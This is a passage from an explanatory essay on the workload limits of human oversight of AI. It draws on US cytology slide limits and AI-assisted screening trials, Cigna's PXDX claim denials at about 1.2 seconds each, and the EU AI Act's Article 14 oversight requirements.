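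The limit also does not hold if the tool takes work out of the queue. The MASAI trial reduced radiologists' workload by removing most second readings. If software approved half of the engineer's pull requests, the engineer could keep up with twice as many agents but would examine no more pull requests than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many faults are in the half that the software approved.

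One projection for cervical screening exceeds the limit of three in the example. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* describes a modelling study for England in which AI cut the staff time needed to review and report slides by almost 70 per cent, equivalent to each person handling about 3.3 times as many slides. If the AI only made reading faster, fixed tasks would have to take up less than a third of the time now. Laboratories have been promised similar gains before, and the results help check the formula.

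### A job with a legal maximum

Cytotechnologists examine slides of cells under a microscope, mostly to find early signs of cervical cancer. In the United States, the law limits how many slides they may examine in a day. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the limit to a 1987 newspaper exposé of "Pap mills", laboratories that gave staff an incentive to rush. Some cytotechnologists were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

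The current US federal rule, published online in the eCFR, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. Laboratories must not treat this number as a target. They must set a limit for each person based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. A qualified colleague must also re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cervical cases that the person judged negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk.

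A limit of 100 slides in 480 minutes allows 4.8 minutes per slide. If a cytotechnologist needed all of that time for each slide, was interrupted as often as the radiologists were, and took a minute to recover from each interruption, she would get through 78. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said people usually spend at most six and a half or seven hours a day at the microscope. The 100-slide limit shrinks in proportion to the time spent examining slides, so someone who does so for four hours may examine no more than 50.

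None of this shows that 4.8 minutes is long enough. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation, attributes the limit to expert consensus. Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing.

Other authorities set very different limits. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy. Over an eight-hour day, the British limit allows 15 minutes per slide, three times as long as the American limit allows. California had a limit of 80 when Paxton wrote. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the state's limit for cervical slides from 80 to 100 per eight hours of actual examination. Someone who spends six and a half hours at the microscope could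 then examine 81 slides instead of 65.

Experts disagree this much even about slides, which are all much alike, so nobody should expect a precise number for pull requests. Choosing t also means deciding how many faults to tolerate. Moriarty suggested working backwards from the share of abnormal slides that a laboratory wants to catch. If its staff could reach that share only by examining 40 or fewer slides a day, the limit should be 40.

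### What happened when machines began to help

In 2003, US regulators approved a machine that scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas for the cytotechnologist to look at. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist reports the slide as negative without examining the rest, but if anything looks abnormal, they must examine the whole slide. Regulators set the maximum at 200 slides a day, twice the limit for unaided work. A rival machine, approved in 2008, got a limit of 170.

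Laboratories then disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of examination. In July 2010, an FDA notice settled the question by giving each kind a weight. The minutes in the table are from Gutierrez's presentation.

| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the areas the machine picked out | 0.5 slide | 2.4 min |
| The whole slide | 1 slide | 4.8 min |
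| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 min |

The total may not exceed 100. If someone has to examine one slide in five in full, each slide counts as 0.7 on average, so they can examine at most 143 a day instead of 200, which is 43 per cent more than without the machine. Paxton reports that most studies found gains of 30 to 50 per cent, so the slides that people had to examine twice could account for most of the gap between those gains and the doubling that regulators first allowed.

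Many cytologists thought even the revised limit was too high. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who had run one of the workload studies, criticises the trials behind the limits. They left out the time people spent checking a patient's history and entering results, which is the s in the formula. They also calculated daily totals from hourly rates, with no allowance for breaks or fatigue. No cytotechnologist had examined as many slides in a day as the highest of these totals.

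Elsheikh describes two studies, each with three cytotechnologists who were asked to increase their pace over several weeks. Above 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each selected area, reviewed fewer slides in full and found fewer abnormalities. Six people are too few to show exactly where performance starts to fall, but a review of other studies found a change at a similar point. At 60 to 103 slides a day, people found more high-grade lesions (the more serious precancerous changes) with the machine than without it, but above 103 the machine no longer helped.

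In most of the cases that people wrongly reported as negative, the machine had selected at least one area containing abnormal cells, but they hadn't recognised them. A briefing that shows the engineer the right page of a website could fail in the same way if the engineer has only seconds to look at it.

The American Society of Cytopathology responded with its own recommendations in 2011. According to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, the society recommended that nobody screen for more than seven hours a day and that a laboratory's staff average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's counting method, which allows six minutes per counted slide instead of 4.8. It also recommended that staff fully review at least 15 per cent of slides, because people tend to do this less often as their workload rises.

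If a fifth of slides need a complete examination, an average of 70 counted slides is 100 actual slides. The society therefore recommended about as many slides a day with the machine as the law had allowed without it, although the society's figure is an average for the laboratory and the legal limit is a maximum for each person. Laboratories would use most of the time saved by the machine to find more disease.

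### Newer AI and the same limit

More recent systems use AI to choose which cells to show. The instructions for one of them, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), again count an AI-assisted review as half a slide, so a cytotechnologist can examine up to 200 cases a day. In the company's trial, teams examined 1,994 slides with and without the AI. They identified 81.5 per cent of the high-grade lesions and cancers with it and 74 per cent under the microscope alone. But they correctly cleared fewer of the other slides with the AI, 94.8 per cent instead of 97.2.

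The 12 cytotechnologists' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster ones were no less accurate. Hologic takes this as evidence that review time didn't affect performance. But, as with fast and slow radiologists, this compares different people, so it doesn't show whether the person who took 148 seconds would be as accurate if told to finish in 46. Also, more than 30 per cent of the slides at every site were abnormal, so the cytotechnologists had no chance to get used to finding nothing.

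A randomised trial at four centres in China also found that AI can make people faster and more accurate. According to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), four non-expert readers caught 85.7 per cent of abnormal cases with AI and 71.3 per cent without it, in less time and with about as many false alarms. An employer can use a gain like this to catch more disease or to examine more slides. Experience with the earlier machines suggests that using all the saved time for extra slides may erase the improvement in accuracy.

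### When the count is only a count of signatures

N can be very large if t is close to zero. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, a doctor working six hours a day could deny 18,000 requests daily.

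Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims for tests or treatments that weren't on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 claims. Cigna denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings.

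One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Reviewing them would take 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At ten minutes each, it would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

Cigna expected other decisions to take much longer. A later report by the same journalists, reproduced by the campaign group PNHP, gives four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. That would allow 90 decisions in six hours. Some of the company's doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job even in four minutes.

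The algorithm may have been right about most of the claims it picked out, but in that case the software did the examining and the doctors' signatures added almost nothing. Few mistakes would have been discovered afterwards, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and decided it had been justified.

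Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. A company that ranked its engineers by the number of pull requests they approved would also be measuring the volume of work handled.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications. It wouldn't normally cover the engineer's coding agents. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

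The article sets no maximum number of outputs per person and no minimum time for each. The only number it sets is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. The article would allow each of them to take 1.2 seconds, unless a regulator decided that this wasn't real verification.

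These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 14, and these guidelines could deal with workload.

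A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. It also questions how well authorities can enforce a duty to make people aware of their own bias. Workload is part of the context. The supplier can provide a clear display and a stop button, but the employer decides how many cases each person must handle.

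Suppose an employer's system ranks 1,000 job applications a day and one person has six hours to oversee it. That allows about 22 seconds per application. Article 14 doesn't directly forbid this, so a regulator would have to show that nobody could oversee the system effectively at that pace. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the overseer can examine at most 36 of the 1,000, and the employer would need a good reason for choosing those 36.
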